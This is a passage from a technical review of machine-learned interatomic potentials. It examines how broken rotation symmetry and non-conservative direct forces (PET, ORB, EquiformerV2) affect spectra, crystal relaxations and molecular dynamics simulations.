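Abbott and colleagues averaged PET's predictions over many orientations, which should have fixed the bad spectra if broken symmetry had caused them. In the 24-orientation test, only 4-bromobenzaldehyde improved appreciably, with its score rising from 0.89 to 0.96. For tetrafluoroaniline, a finer average over 760 rotations and inversions did not bring the spectrum any closer to DFT.

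Averaging the dipole derivatives over orientations also makes each infrared peak lower than its average height across the single orientations. This happens because the intensity is proportional to the squared length of the derivative vector, and the squared length of an average vector equals the average squared length minus the squared equivariance error. Lowering a peak helps only where it was too high. The same holds for Raman peaks.

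Abbott and colleagues conclude that the broken symmetry and the poor spectrum probably have the same cause, which is that the training data barely cover the relevant chemistry. One piece of evidence is that the failures are concentrated in rare types of molecule. For example, four of the test molecules are triaryl phosphines, in which a phosphorus atom is bonded to three aromatic rings, and the training set contains only one.

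Last-layer prediction rigidity, a method that doesn't involve rotation, provides further evidence. It treats PET's final layer as a linear regression and assigns high uncertainty when an atom's last hidden features point in a direction that is rare in the training data. The 5% of molecules with the highest uncertainty accounted for 29 of the 32 infrared spectra that scored below 0.95 and 24 of the 29 Raman spectra that did.

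The problem can be local, as azulene and naphthalene show. Both molecules contain the same atoms, but naphthalene has two six-membered rings, while azulene has a five-membered ring joined to a seven-membered one. PET's predictions are good for naphthalene but bad for azulene. Their uncertainty is more than twice as high for the two carbons shared by azulene's rings as for any atom in naphthalene, and the errors are largest for the vibrations that move those two carbons.

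Averaging did little to reduce the errors, which is good evidence that broken symmetry is not their main cause, since an exactly symmetric version of the same network would make much the same mistakes. The evidence that poor coverage causes them is a correlation. Adding more triaryl phosphines to the training set and checking whether both errors fall would test this directly.

### A large orientation error is a warning, but a small one is no reassurance

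Orientation dependence can be a sign of other errors because the squared equivariance error, A², is one part of the total squared error. The root-mean-square error over all orientations is therefore at least A. If the predicted force on an atom has A = 50 meV/Å, its root-mean-square error must be at least 50 meV/Å.

A gives no upper limit, though, because a network that gives the same wrong answer in every orientation has A = 0.

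Domina and colleagues report a similar pattern in PoLAr-MAE, the classifier of particle tracks. It assigns each point in an event to one of four classes, such as a track or an electron shower. Most labels stay the same when the event is rotated. The labels that change are mainly at branch points and in fine structures, where the classifier is unreliable even without rotation.

This is weaker evidence than the spectra. A label flips when the two most likely classes change places, which takes only a tiny change where their probabilities are nearly equal. The probabilities are also more sensitive there. If they come from the usual softmax function, a small change in the network's raw output moves a probability of 0.5 about 25 times as far as a probability of 0.99. Labels would therefore flip mostly at uncertain points even if the raw outputs varied equally everywhere. Domina and colleagues also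 show the point-by-point errors for only one representative event.

### Seeing one class in every orientation does not teach rotation for another

Perin and Deny (2025), in *On the Ability of Deep Networks to Learn Symmetries from Data*, studied whether a network that has learned rotation for some inputs can apply it to others that the training data covers poorly. They rotated images of handwritten digits in steps of 45° and trained networks on all eight orientations of nine digits. For the tenth digit, they left out the upright images. A network that had learned rotation as a general rule would still recognise those images.

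In tests that left out each digit in turn, a fully connected network, a convolutional network and a vision transformer all did well on new images in orientations they had seen, but much worse on the missing ones. Training for more than 1,000 epochs didn't help, but using smaller steps between orientations did, and with enough angles the networks succeeded.

Perin and Deny explain this with a theory of infinitely wide networks. In this limit, training amounts to *kernel regression*, which predicts the label of a new image from the training labels and a fixed measure of similarity between images, the kernel. Suppose there are two digits, labelled +1 and −1, each in N orientations. Arrange the 2N images in a circle so that the two digits alternate, and assume that the similarity of two images depends only on how far apart they are in the circle. If one image is missing from training, the error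 of its predicted label is

ε = (1/λ_N) / ⟨1/λ⟩.

The λ's are the eigenvalues of the similarity table K, and the angle brackets denote the average over all 2N of them. λ_N is the eigenvalue for the pattern that alternates between +1 and −1 at every step, which is the pattern of the labels. The network gets the label right if ε is below 1.

The formula follows from the standard result that the error at a left-out point i is the ith entry of K⁻¹y divided by the ith diagonal entry of K⁻¹, where y is the list of labels. Since the labels form an eigenvector, K⁻¹ divides them by λ_N. By symmetry, the diagonal entries of K⁻¹ are equal, so each is the average of 1/λ.

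The smallest case has two orientations per digit. Let b be the similarity between the two views of the same digit, and a the similarity between any view of one digit and any view of the other. Each image has similarity 1 with itself.

| Same digit, other view (b) | Other digit (a) | Error ε | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | right |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.97 | barely right |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 1.10 | wrong |
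| 0.9 | 0.40 | 0.17 | right |

The table shows that success requires distinct classes and dense orientations. If the classes are too similar, views of the other digit pull the prediction towards the wrong label. Separating the classes increases λ_N in the formula. When the orientations are dense, the missing view closely resembles one the network has seen. Such close neighbours make some eigenvalues tiny, which increases the average of 1/λ.

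According to the formula, having seen the other digit in every orientation doesn't lower the network's error. When a = 0, the error is 1 − b, and the other digit has no effect. The kernel is fixed before training, so examples of one digit can't change which views of another count as similar. If the kernel already treats all views of an image as identical, b is 1 and the error is zero. Perin and Deny prove the corresponding result for shifted images and a convolutional network that averages over the whole picture before its output. When they replace the averaging with a fully connected layer, the guarantee no longer holds.

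Real digits don't alternate evenly in the circle, so Perin and Deny average the similarity table to make it fit the formula. The formula still tracks the exact kernel error for most of the architectures they tried. The theory doesn't account for how the kernels of real networks change during training, but the trained networks failed in much the same way.

One convolutional network was an exception. Its errors on pairs of rotated digits were remarkably low, even though it averaged over the whole picture, which builds in symmetry under shifts but not rotations. Perin and Deny suggest that it recognises small pieces of a digit that look alike in different orientations. A version whose filters didn't overlap failed on some pairs.

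Perin and Deny conclude that conventional networks have no mechanism for learning a symmetry that isn't built in. This seems too strong for networks trained on atomic structures, because Shen and colleagues found that Proteína, trained on rotated proteins, soon handled rotation well for proteins it had never seen. The exception above may reconcile the results. New molecules consist largely of familiar pieces, such as a carbon atom with three hydrogens, and a large training set contains these pieces in many orientations. The pieces may therefore meet the density condition even if the whole molecule is new. If so, the learned symmetry should be weakest where a local arrangement of atoms is rare, as it is in Abbott and colleagues' spectra.

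### An invariance that holds for digits and fails for clothes

Perin and Deny left some orientations out of training, but a network can also encounter an unfamiliar kind of object after seeing every training example in every orientation. In *On genuine invariance learning without weight-tying*, Moskalev, Sepliarskaia and colleagues (2023) trained a small fully connected network on digits in all four quarter-turn orientations, leaving out the 9 because it looks like an upside-down 6. The network classified 94.0% of test digits correctly, compared with 94.6% for a network with the symmetry built in.

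The two networks reached their answers differently. For each orientation of a digit, the researchers mapped the pixels that most influenced the decision, then rotated the maps back to upright and compared them. The maps were identical for the network with built-in symmetry, but their average cosine similarity was only 0.17 for the network without it, so that network was relying on largely separate features for each orientation.

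Moskalev and colleagues then gradually blended the digits with small pictures of clothing. Even a slight blend made the free network's predicted probabilities depend much more on orientation. The network with built-in symmetry remained exactly invariant and kept more of its original accuracy.

On ordinary digits, the free network's raw outputs already changed a great deal with orientation, but its probabilities hardly did. Once a network is nearly certain of a label, even large changes in the raw outputs leave the probability close to 1. Blended pictures presumably made the network less certain and so exposed its existing dependence on orientation, which is why it may be misleading to say that the network lost its invariance. A potential's energies and forces are raw outputs, with no conversion to probabilities that could mask a symmetry error. Testing a potential's equivariance error on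 familiar structures therefore reveals more than testing a classifier's labels.

Moskalev and colleagues caution that other architectures and kinds of data may behave differently. Their network had only 230,000 weights and no built-in information about which pixels are neighbours. Perin and Deny point to later theoretical results for ensembles, including the theorem discussed earlier. That theorem holds even on unfamiliar inputs, but it covers the average of many networks rather than an individual network, so it doesn't contradict the experiment.

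### Training sets in which the molecules already face one way

When training doesn't include random rotations, an input can be unfamiliar just because of its orientation. Lawrence, Hofgard and colleagues (2025), in *To Augment or Not to Augment?*, test whether a dataset favors some orientations. They rotate half of it at random, leave the other half alone, and train a small network to tell the halves apart. The network's accuracy on new examples can't exceed 50% if the original examples face in all directions equally, but can approach 100% if they all face the same way.

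The researchers found strong alignment in several standard collections. On QM9, a set of 133,000 small organic molecules, the network's accuracy was about 98%, probably because the software that generated the molecular structures has an option to align them. OC20, which contains molecules on catalyst surfaces, is also strongly aligned, most likely because the surfaces lie parallel to the x–y plane.

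A model trained on aligned data without augmentation can score well on a test set aligned the same way but do poorly on rotated examples. Lawrence and colleagues exposed this weakness by rotating only the test examples. The table shows results for a molecule's dipole strength, the energy gap between its highest filled and lowest empty electron levels, and recognition of 40 kinds of object in ModelNet40.

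| | Nothing rotated | Only test rotated | Only training rotated | Both rotated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QM9 dipole, error in debye | 0.291 | 0.412 | 0.262 | 0.263 |
| QM9 energy gap, error in eV | 0.195 | 0.260 | 0.183 | 0.183 |
| ModelNet40, correct answers | 78.65% | 16.48% | 62.75% | 61.89% |

Object recognition collapsed when only the test examples were rotated, while the molecular errors rose by 42% and 33%. Rotated molecules may be easier than rotated objects for a network without built-in symmetry, because a molecule's parts face in more directions than the whole. When Lawrence and colleagues cut the QM9 molecules into small neighbourhoods of bonded atoms, the accuracy of the alignment test fell from 98.5% to 67.6%. They used this result to suggest why symmetry-aware methods help on aligned data, not to explain the difference between molecules and objects.

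Augmentation removed the weakness in both cases, but its effect on unrotated test examples differed. It improved predictions for molecules, even though the test molecules were still aligned. For objects, it reduced accuracy from 78.65% to 62.75%, because the usual orientation of a chair or a lamp helps to identify it. An isolated molecule's orientation gives no information about its energy, because it depends only on the choice of coordinates.

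The alignment test could also help interpret experiments without augmentation, for instance by checking whether EScAIP's training molecules really faced in different directions. A trained potential is best tested on rotated structures, because testing it on a held-out sample from an aligned collection can't reveal that the symmetry is missing.

### Larger molecules and repeated crystals

In 2026, Abbott and colleagues tested networks trained with random rotations to predict the electron density of molecules. They used 50 molecules similar to the training data, with 12 to 20 atoms, and 50 from a separate out-of-distribution set, with 26 to 59 atoms. For each molecule, they derived the dipole moment from the predicted density and compared its spread over 52 orientations with its total error.

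The spread was smaller than the total error for 38 to 50 of the 50 molecules, depending on the model and the test set. Most of the exceptions were familiar molecules, where the total error was smallest. So on unfamiliar molecules, the total error generally grew more than the spread across orientations, and rotation symmetry was not the first thing to fail.

The training method made a large difference. The least accurate model, which learned the density's coefficients directly, had a median spread of up to 18.5 meV in energy and 0.20 debye in dipole moment on unfamiliar molecules. Two models with the same backbone, trained on better-chosen targets to minimise the error in the density itself, had a median spread of at most 0.05 debye in dipole moment. Their energy spread was no larger than the calculation's numerical noise, so it can't show whether the symmetry got worse.

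Crystals provide another test of how a network handles size. A program describes a crystal by a box of atoms, called the cell, which repeats in every direction. Treating two neighbouring cells as one larger cell describes the same crystal, so the energy per cell should exactly double. A network that connects atoms only within a cutoff distance gets this right automatically, because each atom has the same neighbours in both descriptions. A network that connects every atom in the cell to every other may get it wrong, because the larger cell connects each atom to additional atoms at new distances.

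Hänseroth and Dreßler include this comparison in a test of whether predictions depend on how the crystal is described. For the same test, they also skew the cell, shift the atoms and change their order. PET scores above 0.99 on this test, although its rotation score is 0.000. AllScAIP, which connects all the atoms, scores 0.15 with gradient forces and 0.001 with direct forces. They attribute AllScAIP's low scores to the repeated cell.

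The all-to-all connections are a more likely cause than the training data. Both AllScAIP models trained only on molecules, with no crystals, but three eSEN models trained on the same collection score between 0.85 and 0.95, and those models use a cutoff instead of all-to-all connections.

Not every low score on this test comes from such connections. M3GNet, an older potential with a cutoff, scores only 0.29, and Hänseroth and Dreßler suspect the cause is the code that lists neighbouring atoms in a skewed cell. The scoring is also strict, as it is for rotation, so even a score of 0.001 may correspond to a small absolute error.

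### What a built-in symmetry guarantees on unfamiliar inputs

Exact equivariance is a property of the network's formula and holds for any input, however strange. The true forces also rotate with the molecule, so the error must do the same:

‖f(gx) − y(gx)‖ = ‖ρ(g)[f(x) − y(x)]‖ = ‖f(x) − y(x)‖,

where y(x) is the true answer. The last step holds because a rotation doesn't change the length of a vector. If a constrained model gets the force on an atom wrong by 0.3 eV/Å in one orientation, it gets it wrong by 0.3 eV/Å in all of them. The symmetry doesn't make that number any smaller.

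Exact rotation symmetry does rule out some mistakes. For example, the net force on an atom at the centre of a perfect octahedron of identical neighbours is zero, because the arrangement favours no direction. A model with this symmetry must predict zero there, even for combinations of elements absent from its training data. A network without the constraint may predict a small force in some arbitrary direction. Most real arrangements are less symmetric, and for them the model must still learn the size and direction of the force in a given orientation.

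Ananth and Yue (2026), in *On the Theoretical Limits of Learning Unconstrained Interatomic Potentials*, show that symmetry alone doesn't guarantee accurate predictions. Under stated assumptions, they construct potentials that depend only on nearby atoms, respect all the symmetries of space and have a very small error per atom. In a large enough system, these potentials can still put almost all the equilibrium probability on the wrong arrangements, because small errors at many atoms add up. They stress that this is a worst case and doesn't mean any particular potential fails. Direct comparisons are needed to determine how accurate free and constrained models are on unfamiliar chemistry.

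Building in a symmetry also removes one way to detect errors. When PET has learned a molecule badly, its predictions often change as the molecule rotates, and a user can notice this without a reference calculation. A model with exact rotation symmetry gives consistent predictions across orientations even when they are wrong, so its user needs another sign of error, such as an atom whose hidden features are rare or disagreement between separately trained networks.

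## Testing whether predicted forces conserve energy

To test whether a model's direct forces conserve energy, a user has to move the atoms relative to one another and see how the forces change. Rotating the whole structure doesn't test this, because forces that turn correctly with a molecule can still do net work around a closed loop. Neither test needs quantum calculations.

### From loops to a matrix

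Nobody can check the work around every closed path, but very small paths are enough. Pick two coordinates a and b, which may belong to different atoms. Increase a by δa, increase b by δb, then reduce a and b again, so that the atoms trace a tiny rectangle. The work along opposite sides would cancel if the forces were the same on both. They differ slightly, and the total is

W = (∂F_b/∂a − ∂F_a/∂b) δa δb.

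The bracket is the difference between two entries of the Jacobian on opposite sides of the diagonal. If the Jacobian is symmetric everywhere, the work around any tiny rectangle is zero. The work around a larger loop is also zero, because tiny rectangles can fill the loop and the work along their shared sides cancels. *Specialized machine learning force fields for materials dynamics* (a 2026 review) calls this symmetry the local integrability condition.

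Any square matrix J is the sum of a symmetric part and an antisymmetric part, J_anti = (J − Jᵀ)/2, where Jᵀ is J with rows and columns swapped. In *The dark side of the forces*, Bigi and colleagues measure the violation by the ratio

η = ‖J_anti‖ / ‖J‖,

where ‖J‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. (They write λ for this ratio.) Conservative forces have η = 0, and forces with no conservative part have η = 1. A large matrix of unrelated random numbers has η ≈ 0.71, since half of its squared size is antisymmetric.

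### A spring with a swirl

Suppose a spring of stiffness k pulls a particle towards the origin of a plane, and the whirlpool force from the first section, now with strength c, pushes it sideways:

F = (−kx − cy, −ky + cx).

The Jacobian has −k in both diagonal entries and −c and c in the off-diagonal entries. The symmetric part contributes 2k² to the squared size and the antisymmetric part contributes 2c², so η = c/√(k² + c²). On a counterclockwise circle of radius r, the spring does no work and the swirl does 2πcr² of work.

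With k = 10 eV/Å² and c = 0.05 eV/Å², η is 0.5%. A lap at r = 0.1 Å then adds 3 meV. The particle's total energy on this circle is kr², or 100 meV, so it gains about 3% per lap and doubles its energy after 22 laps. For an oxygen atom, that takes less than two picoseconds. A clockwise orbit loses energy at the same rate, but a vibration along a straight line is an equal mixture of clockwise and counterclockwise orbits, and the growing counterclockwise part soon dominates.

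The energy gain depends on η and on how much the spring's stiffness differs between x and y. If the spring is stiffer along x than along y by more than 2c, the particle keeps switching between clockwise and counterclockwise motion, and its energy stays bounded. A swirl therefore adds energy mainly to vibrations with nearly equal frequencies, of which liquids have many.

### Four direct-force models on water

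Bigi and colleagues computed η for four models on a few structures of liquid water. They also calculated the work around one closed path, along which a single water molecule rotates and deforms while all the others stay fixed.

| Direct-force model | Trained on this water data | η | Work around the path |
|---|---|---|---|
| PET | yes | 0.004 | 132 meV |
| ORB-v2 | no | 0.015 | 15 meV |
| EquiformerV2 | no | 0.017 | −241 meV |
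| SOAP-BPNN | yes | 0.032 | −410 meV |

SOAP-BPNN is an older type of small network that takes a hand-designed description of each atom's surroundings as input. ORB and EquiformerV2 are general-purpose models that were not trained on this dataset, so the table does not compare architectures fairly. The EquiformerV2 used for the path was also larger than the one used elsewhere in the study.

All four values of η are far below 0.71, yet the forces from three of the four models do more than 26 meV of work around the path, which is the typical thermal energy at room temperature. The two measures also rank the models differently. ORB has nearly four times PET's η but does about a ninth as much work. Work can be positive along one stretch of a path and negative along the next, so a small total may be luck. Bigi and colleagues also note that the choice of path is arbitrary. They find that η roughly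 matches how stable the models are in simulations. EquiformerV2 is an exception, since its temperature drifts about as fast as PET's despite an η four times as large.

### The relative asymmetry is largest between distant atoms

Each pair of atoms has a 3×3 block of the Jacobian, so η can also be calculated for a single pair. Bigi and colleagues plotted these blocks against distance for one water structure. The whole block shrinks as the atoms get further apart, but its antisymmetric part shrinks more slowly. At around 6 Å the antisymmetric part is about as large as the whole block, so the pair's η approaches 1. The overall η stays small because close pairs contribute most of the sum of squares.

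Distant pairs matter most for slow motions in which many atoms move together. Neighbouring atoms then stay nearly the same distance apart, so the stiff bonds between them hardly resist the motion. The remaining stiffness is small, and the asymmetry does not necessarily shrink with it. In the spring example, reducing k from 10 to 1 eV/Å² while keeping the same swirl raises η from 0.5% to 5% and the gain per lap from 3% to 37%. Although each lap takes about three times as long, the energy grows about three times as fast per unit time.

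Training on forces also gives these slow motions little weight. At a given temperature, every vibration has the same average potential energy, but its mean squared force is proportional to its frequency squared. In the water data, the forces within molecules are four times as large as the net forces on whole molecules, so they count about 16 times as much in a squared loss. A model can therefore have a low average force error and still describe diffusion or a phase transition poorly.

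### Force errors are no substitute for the test

Bigi and colleagues trained PET on the same water data with direct forces and with gradient forces. The average force error was 24.8 meV/Å for direct forces and 19.4 meV/Å for gradient forces. The energy errors were 1.42 and 0.55 meV per atom, respectively.

Part of this gap arises because the direct model draws on a smaller region around each atom. Its force on an atom depends only on the surroundings that the network has gathered for that atom. A gradient force also includes how moving the atom changes its neighbours' energies, which depend on atoms further away. Adding a third round of message passing extends the range of both models, and it reduced the direct model's error more. In models trained only on forces, the direct error fell from 32.8 to 24.3 meV/Å and the gradient error from 20.8 to 18.6 meV/Å.

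The water dataset is small, and the order can reverse on other datasets. Lysogorskiy and colleagues note that direct models sometimes report lower errors on benchmarks, plausibly because they can fit the forces without also matching an energy. *ADAPT* (2025) describes a direct potential, with separate networks for energies and forces, that beats leading models on its target benchmarks. A low force error doesn't show that the forces conserve energy, though *ADAPT* cites work questioning whether relaxing or screening structures needs strict conservation.

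### Tests that avoid the full Jacobian

Computing the Jacobian from small displacements takes two force evaluations per coordinate, or 1,152 for a box of 64 water molecules. Hänseroth and Dreßler use tests that need less computation in their comparison of 64 potentials.

The tester shifts one coordinate slightly in each direction and records how the force along another changes, then swaps the coordinates and compares the two results. Each pair takes four force evaluations, and the standard test uses 12 random pairs.

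A small random sample of coordinate pairs can miss the largest asymmetries. Hänseroth and Dreßler checked the method by adding a swirl of strength 0.5 eV/Å² about the centre of a cluster of 13 argon atoms. Over 30 random pairs, the average asymmetry was 0.018 eV/Å² and the largest was 0.078. The swirl produces this largest value between the x coordinate of one atom and the y coordinate of another (2 × 0.5/13). It produces 0.92 between the x and y coordinates of the same atom, but only 13 of the 741 possible pairs are of this kind. The sample evidently contained none of them, and including just one would have more than doubled the average.

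Moving every coordinate at once reduces this problem. The tester draws two random directions **u** and **w** in the space of all coordinates, moves the atoms slightly along **u**, and measures the change in force along **w**. This gives **w**·J**u**, and swapping the directions gives **u**·J**w**. The two are equal for every choice of directions only if J is symmetric. Each pair of directions again takes four force evaluations, however many atoms there are.

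Hänseroth and Dreßler use eight pairs on a group of three atoms and merge the result with a different test, so their table doesn't show it separately. The same measurements can also estimate η itself:

η² = ⟨(**w**·J**u** − **u**·J**w**)²⟩ / 4⟨(**w**·J**u**)²⟩,

where the angle brackets are averages over random pairs of directions. About 100 pairs, or 400 force evaluations, should give η to within roughly 10%. That makes it practical to monitor η on large structures.

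**Bond scans.** The tester moves one atom of a bonded pair along the bond, from 0.15 Å inward to 0.15 Å outward, and compares the predicted force with the slope of the predicted energy. This checks whether the model's forces and energies agree, which is not quite the same as checking whether the forces conserve energy. In one of Hänseroth and Dreßler's own checks, the forces were the exact gradient of an energy, but the model output a slightly different energy. It scored only 0.43, even though those forces would do no net work around any closed loop. A model can also pass without conserving energy, because a scan along a bond can't detect a swirl in the forces that acts only perpendicular to the bond.

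Measuring energy drift in a constant-energy simulation tests the property that users care about, but it takes many steps and doesn't identify the cause of the drift. In a version of ORB-v3 with gradient forces, energy drifts when the model limits the number of neighbours per atom, because the limit creates small jumps in the energy. Too long a time step also causes errors. According to the 2026 review, simulations with a thermostat need different criteria because they are not meant to keep the energy constant.

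### Why running a simulation backwards does not reveal the fault

Hänseroth and Dreßler also run a simulation forward for 100 steps, reverse all the velocities, and run it for another 100. The atoms should return to where they started. Direct-force models can pass this test even when they create energy.

The standard integration method, velocity Verlet, updates the velocities using the forces at the current positions, moves the atoms, and updates the velocities again using the forces at the new positions. After the reversal, the atoms pass through the same positions in the opposite order, with the same forces acting on them, so each step exactly undoes an earlier one. This holds for any force that depends only on position. In the spring example, a particle that gained energy on counterclockwise laps loses all of it on clockwise ones.

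Hänseroth and Dreßler demonstrated this by turning every force in an exact potential by 0.05 radians. For the spring, this is equivalent to a swirl with η = 5%. In the reversal test, the atoms returned to within 10⁻¹⁵ Å of their starting points, but in a separate 800-femtosecond run the cluster gained 3.3 eV. The reversal test is useful for finding forces that depend on the simulation's history, for example through an outdated list of neighbours.

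### What ORB-v3's scores show

The table shows three of the four designs in the comparison that have both direct and gradient versions. The scores are again averages over ten elements. An average mismatch of 0.05 eV/Å in the bond scan, or an asymmetry of 0.02 eV/Å² in the push-and-response test, scores 0.37. The fourth design, AllScAIP, scores only 0.50 in the bond scan and 0.29 in the push-and-response test, even with gradient forces.

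| Model | Bond scan: direct | Bond scan: gradient | Push and response: direct | Push and response: gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORB-v3 | 0.21 | 0.82 | 0.13 | 0.42 |
| eSEN (small) | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.09 | 0.99 |
| EquiformerV3 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.16 | 0.99 |

The two ORB-v3 models share the main part of their network, while the two EquiformerV3 models differ in their training data, so the ORB-v3 pair gives a cleaner comparison of direct and gradient forces. The ORB-v3 scores imply an average bond-scan mismatch of at least 79 meV/Å with direct forces and at least 10 meV/Å with gradient forces. The corresponding asymmetries are at least 41 and 17 meV/Å².

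Hänseroth and Dreßler conclude from the bond scan that a direct model can learn part of the law. ORB-v3 has the highest bond-scan score they report for a direct model. But its energies and forces both approximate DFT, so they would agree better as each became more accurate, even if the network had learned nothing about conservation. In the push-and-response test, which doesn't use the energy, direct ORB-v3 scores below both EquiformerV2 models (0.19 and 0.20) and direct EquiformerV3.

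One could test whether a network has learned conservation beyond what its general accuracy implies by measuring how much of the total error in its force Jacobian is antisymmetric. The true Jacobian is symmetric, so any antisymmetric part is error. If the errors were random with respect to this symmetry, about half of the squared error would be antisymmetric. A much smaller share would show that the network had learned conservation specifically. This comparison needs second derivatives from DFT, and neither group reports it.

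The gradient version of ORB-v3 should score 1, since its forces come from an energy, but it scores lower. Single precision alone doesn't explain the shortfall. On an exact potential for silicon, single precision and the coarser steps it requires caused a bond-scan mismatch of only 0.6 meV/Å, and PET's gradient models, which also run in single precision, score above 0.99 on both tests. Limiting the number of neighbours doesn't explain it either, because the ORB-v3 in the table has no such limit and a version limited to 20 neighbours scores about the same (0.76 and 0.43).

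A more likely cause is less precise arithmetic inside the network. Bigi and colleagues found that ORB-v2's default settings reduced the precision of matrix multiplication. With those settings, only 3% of their attempts to relax a distorted water molecule converged, compared with 69% at full single precision. The push-and-response test divides differences in force by a displacement of about 0.02 Å, so if ORB-v3 ran in a similar mode, random force errors of about 0.2 meV/Å would be enough to explain its score.

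A rough energy surface could also explain the asymmetry. Where the energy bends sharply, finite displacements can give unequal responses even though the exact derivatives are equal. ORB-v3's gradient version scores 0.72 on a separate smoothness test, compared with 0.99 for PET. Repeating the tests in double precision with smaller steps would show how much of the asymmetry is numerical. The same numerical errors presumably lower the direct version's scores too, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the force type.

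### Do larger models and datasets reduce the asymmetry?

In 2025, Bigi and colleagues expected larger datasets and more expressive models to reduce the problem, because the forces in the data are conservative. There is little evidence for this so far. PET's low η on water shows that a model's forces can be nearly conservative on the kind of structure it trained on, but nobody in these studies measured η while changing only the model's size or the amount of data.

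Two rough comparisons of Hänseroth and Dreßler's scores show that better agreement between forces and energies doesn't guarantee a more symmetric Jacobian. The medium-sized direct eSEN scores slightly higher than the small one in the bond scan (0.013 against 0.006) but lower in the push-and-response test (0.067 against 0.086). The two EquiformerV2 models have the same number of weights but different training data. One scores much higher than the other in the bond scan (0.15 against 0.03), but they score almost the same in the push-and-response test.

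Direct forces also remain at a practical disadvantage in large models. In their 2026 paper, Bigi and colleagues trained a PET model with 730 million weights and used it to predict how well crystals conduct heat, which depends on how the forces change as atoms move. The error was 0.119 with gradient forces and 0.197 with direct forces. Most programs for crystal vibrations make the Jacobian symmetric before using it, so the asymmetry probably accounts for little of this difference. The symmetric part of the direct model's Jacobian must also be less accurate, and η does not measure that.

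## What the broken laws do in a simulation

A simulation applies a network's forces up to a million times, so a tiny violation of a law can average out, shift the result by a fixed amount, or build up. Errors in a learned rotation symmetry usually do one of the first two. If the forces are the gradient of an energy that depends slightly on orientation, the atoms still move according to a well-defined but slightly wrong energy function. Forces that the network predicts directly are not the gradient of any energy function, and their errors tend to build up.

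### Rotation errors show in a lone molecule but not in a liquid

In *Probing the effects of broken symmetries in machine learning*, Langer, Pozdnyakov and Ceriotti (2024) looked for such effects in water. They trained PET on randomly rotated snapshots of the liquid, with forces computed as gradients of the predicted energy. They then ran simulations with the raw predictions and with predictions averaged over 18 rotations and their inverted copies. The averaging cut the orientation error in the forces at least tenfold. Both versions use the same weights, so any difference between them comes from the broken symmetry.

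The hardest test was a single molecule in empty space, because the network was trained only on liquid. The orientation error in its forces averaged 12 meV/Å, ten times the figure for the liquid. The molecule's angular momentum slowly changed direction, because the predicted energy depended on orientation and this produced a torque. The torque was almost perpendicular to the angular momentum, so the molecule kept spinning at nearly the same rate. The total energy stayed constant for several nanoseconds, as it should when the forces are the gradient of an energy.

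At a constant temperature of 300 K, the molecule also spent slightly more time in some orientations than in others. Its energy was off by 2.7 meV on average, compared with a typical thermal energy of 26 meV. An orientation whose energy is 2.7 meV too low is about 11% too common (e^(2.7/26) ≈ 1.11). A longer run doesn't increase this bias.

Langer and colleagues simulated a box of 512 molecules for a nanosecond and found no preferred orientation. Averaging did not change the distances between oxygen atoms, the relative orientations of neighbouring molecules, or the rates at which molecules diffused and turned, to within statistical error.

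They also relaxed nine ice crystals that differ only in how the hydrogen atoms are arranged. Their energies differ by only 0.3 meV per molecule, so a small dependence on orientation could have changed which crystals came out lower in energy. The raw network's relative energies were within about 0.02 meV per molecule of the averaged ones, and the relaxed atomic positions differed by about 0.001 Å.

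Langer and colleagues caution that testing can never rule out grossly wrong predictions for some structure. A liquid is also an easy test, because its molecules face in all directions and many orientation errors cancel. The atoms of a crystal keep their orientation, so the same error can push in the same direction at every step.

### When a small orientation error changes the answer

Bigi and colleagues (2026) show how this can happen with titanium. At high temperature its atoms form a body-centred cubic (BCC) crystal. At low temperature this arrangement is unstable, but its symmetry makes the force on every atom zero and the stress equal along all three axes. A relaxation with an exactly equivariant network therefore stays at BCC. PET predicts slightly unequal stresses, so the crystal relaxes to a locally stable structure close to face-centred cubic (FCC). When they started from titanium's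 stable low-temperature form, which is hexagonal, the same kind of error distorted the crystal only slightly.

The difference comes from what the true forces do after the first small push. Near a stable minimum with stiffness k, a false force g shifts the structure by only g/k. At an unstable point, the true forces grow as the structure moves away, so the displacement grows exponentially once g has started it. Making g ten times smaller delays the departure by a fixed time but doesn't prevent it. This fits the researchers' finding that averaging the predictions over orientations made the stresses more equal but only postponed the slide.

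Bigi and colleagues suggest that moving away from an unstable structure may even be useful, but it is a problem for someone who wants to know whether BCC titanium is stable. The calculated vibrations correctly include unstable ones if the program holds the crystal's symmetry fixed, but if the crystal relaxes freely, it stops being BCC and the program finds no unstable vibrations.

Smaller distortions can also cause a program to misclassify a crystal's symmetry. The researchers relaxed 256,963 crystals and counted how many kept their initial symmetry, using two tolerances for atomic positions.

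| Tolerance | PET, gradient forces | PET, direct forces |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 Å | 70% | 16% |
| 0.1 Å | 88% | 81% |

The direct model's figure is only 16% mainly because its forces don't turn exactly with the crystal. If they did, they would preserve the crystal's symmetry even without conserving energy. Averaging over orientations raised the figure to 77%.

A crystal's assigned symmetry class can depend on the tolerance. After relaxation with direct forces, hexagonal titanium is classed as hexagonal at 0.1 Å, orthorhombic at 0.01 Å and triclinic, the least symmetric class, at 0.001 Å. Programs that plot a crystal's vibrations, or phonons, use this class to choose which wave directions to show, so the plot can look quite different when the class changes. The total number of vibrations at each frequency hardly changes, because it includes all directions.

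On a large benchmark, the broken rotation symmetry modestly reduces the average accuracy of PET with gradient forces. Without averaging over orientations, the deviation of relaxed structures from DFT rises from 0.060 to 0.070, and the share of crystals correctly classified as stable or unstable falls from 97.7% to 97.5%. The error in thermal conductivity doesn't change.

### Direct forces heat an isolated liquid

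Breaking energy conservation is much worse, as the water simulations in *The dark side of the forces* show. Bigi and colleagues ran PET at constant total energy with either direct or gradient forces, starting from liquid water near 300 K. With gradient forces, the temperature fluctuated around its starting value. With direct forces, it rose by about 7 K per picosecond. At that rate, the water passes its normal boiling point after about 10 picoseconds, whereas useful simulations often last a nanosecond or more. With the general-purpose model ORB-v2, the water heated about ten times faster.

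Graphene, amorphous carbon and aluminium, like water, heated up in simulations with ORB-v2 and EquiformerV2. Two models with gradient forces kept all three materials at steady temperatures.

Gradient models don't conserve energy perfectly either, because a simulation moves in finite steps. But with a suitable time step, the simulation nearly conserves a slightly altered energy function, called the shadow Hamiltonian, so the energy fluctuates without drifting steadily. Models that predict forces directly have no Hamiltonian, so their energy can drift.

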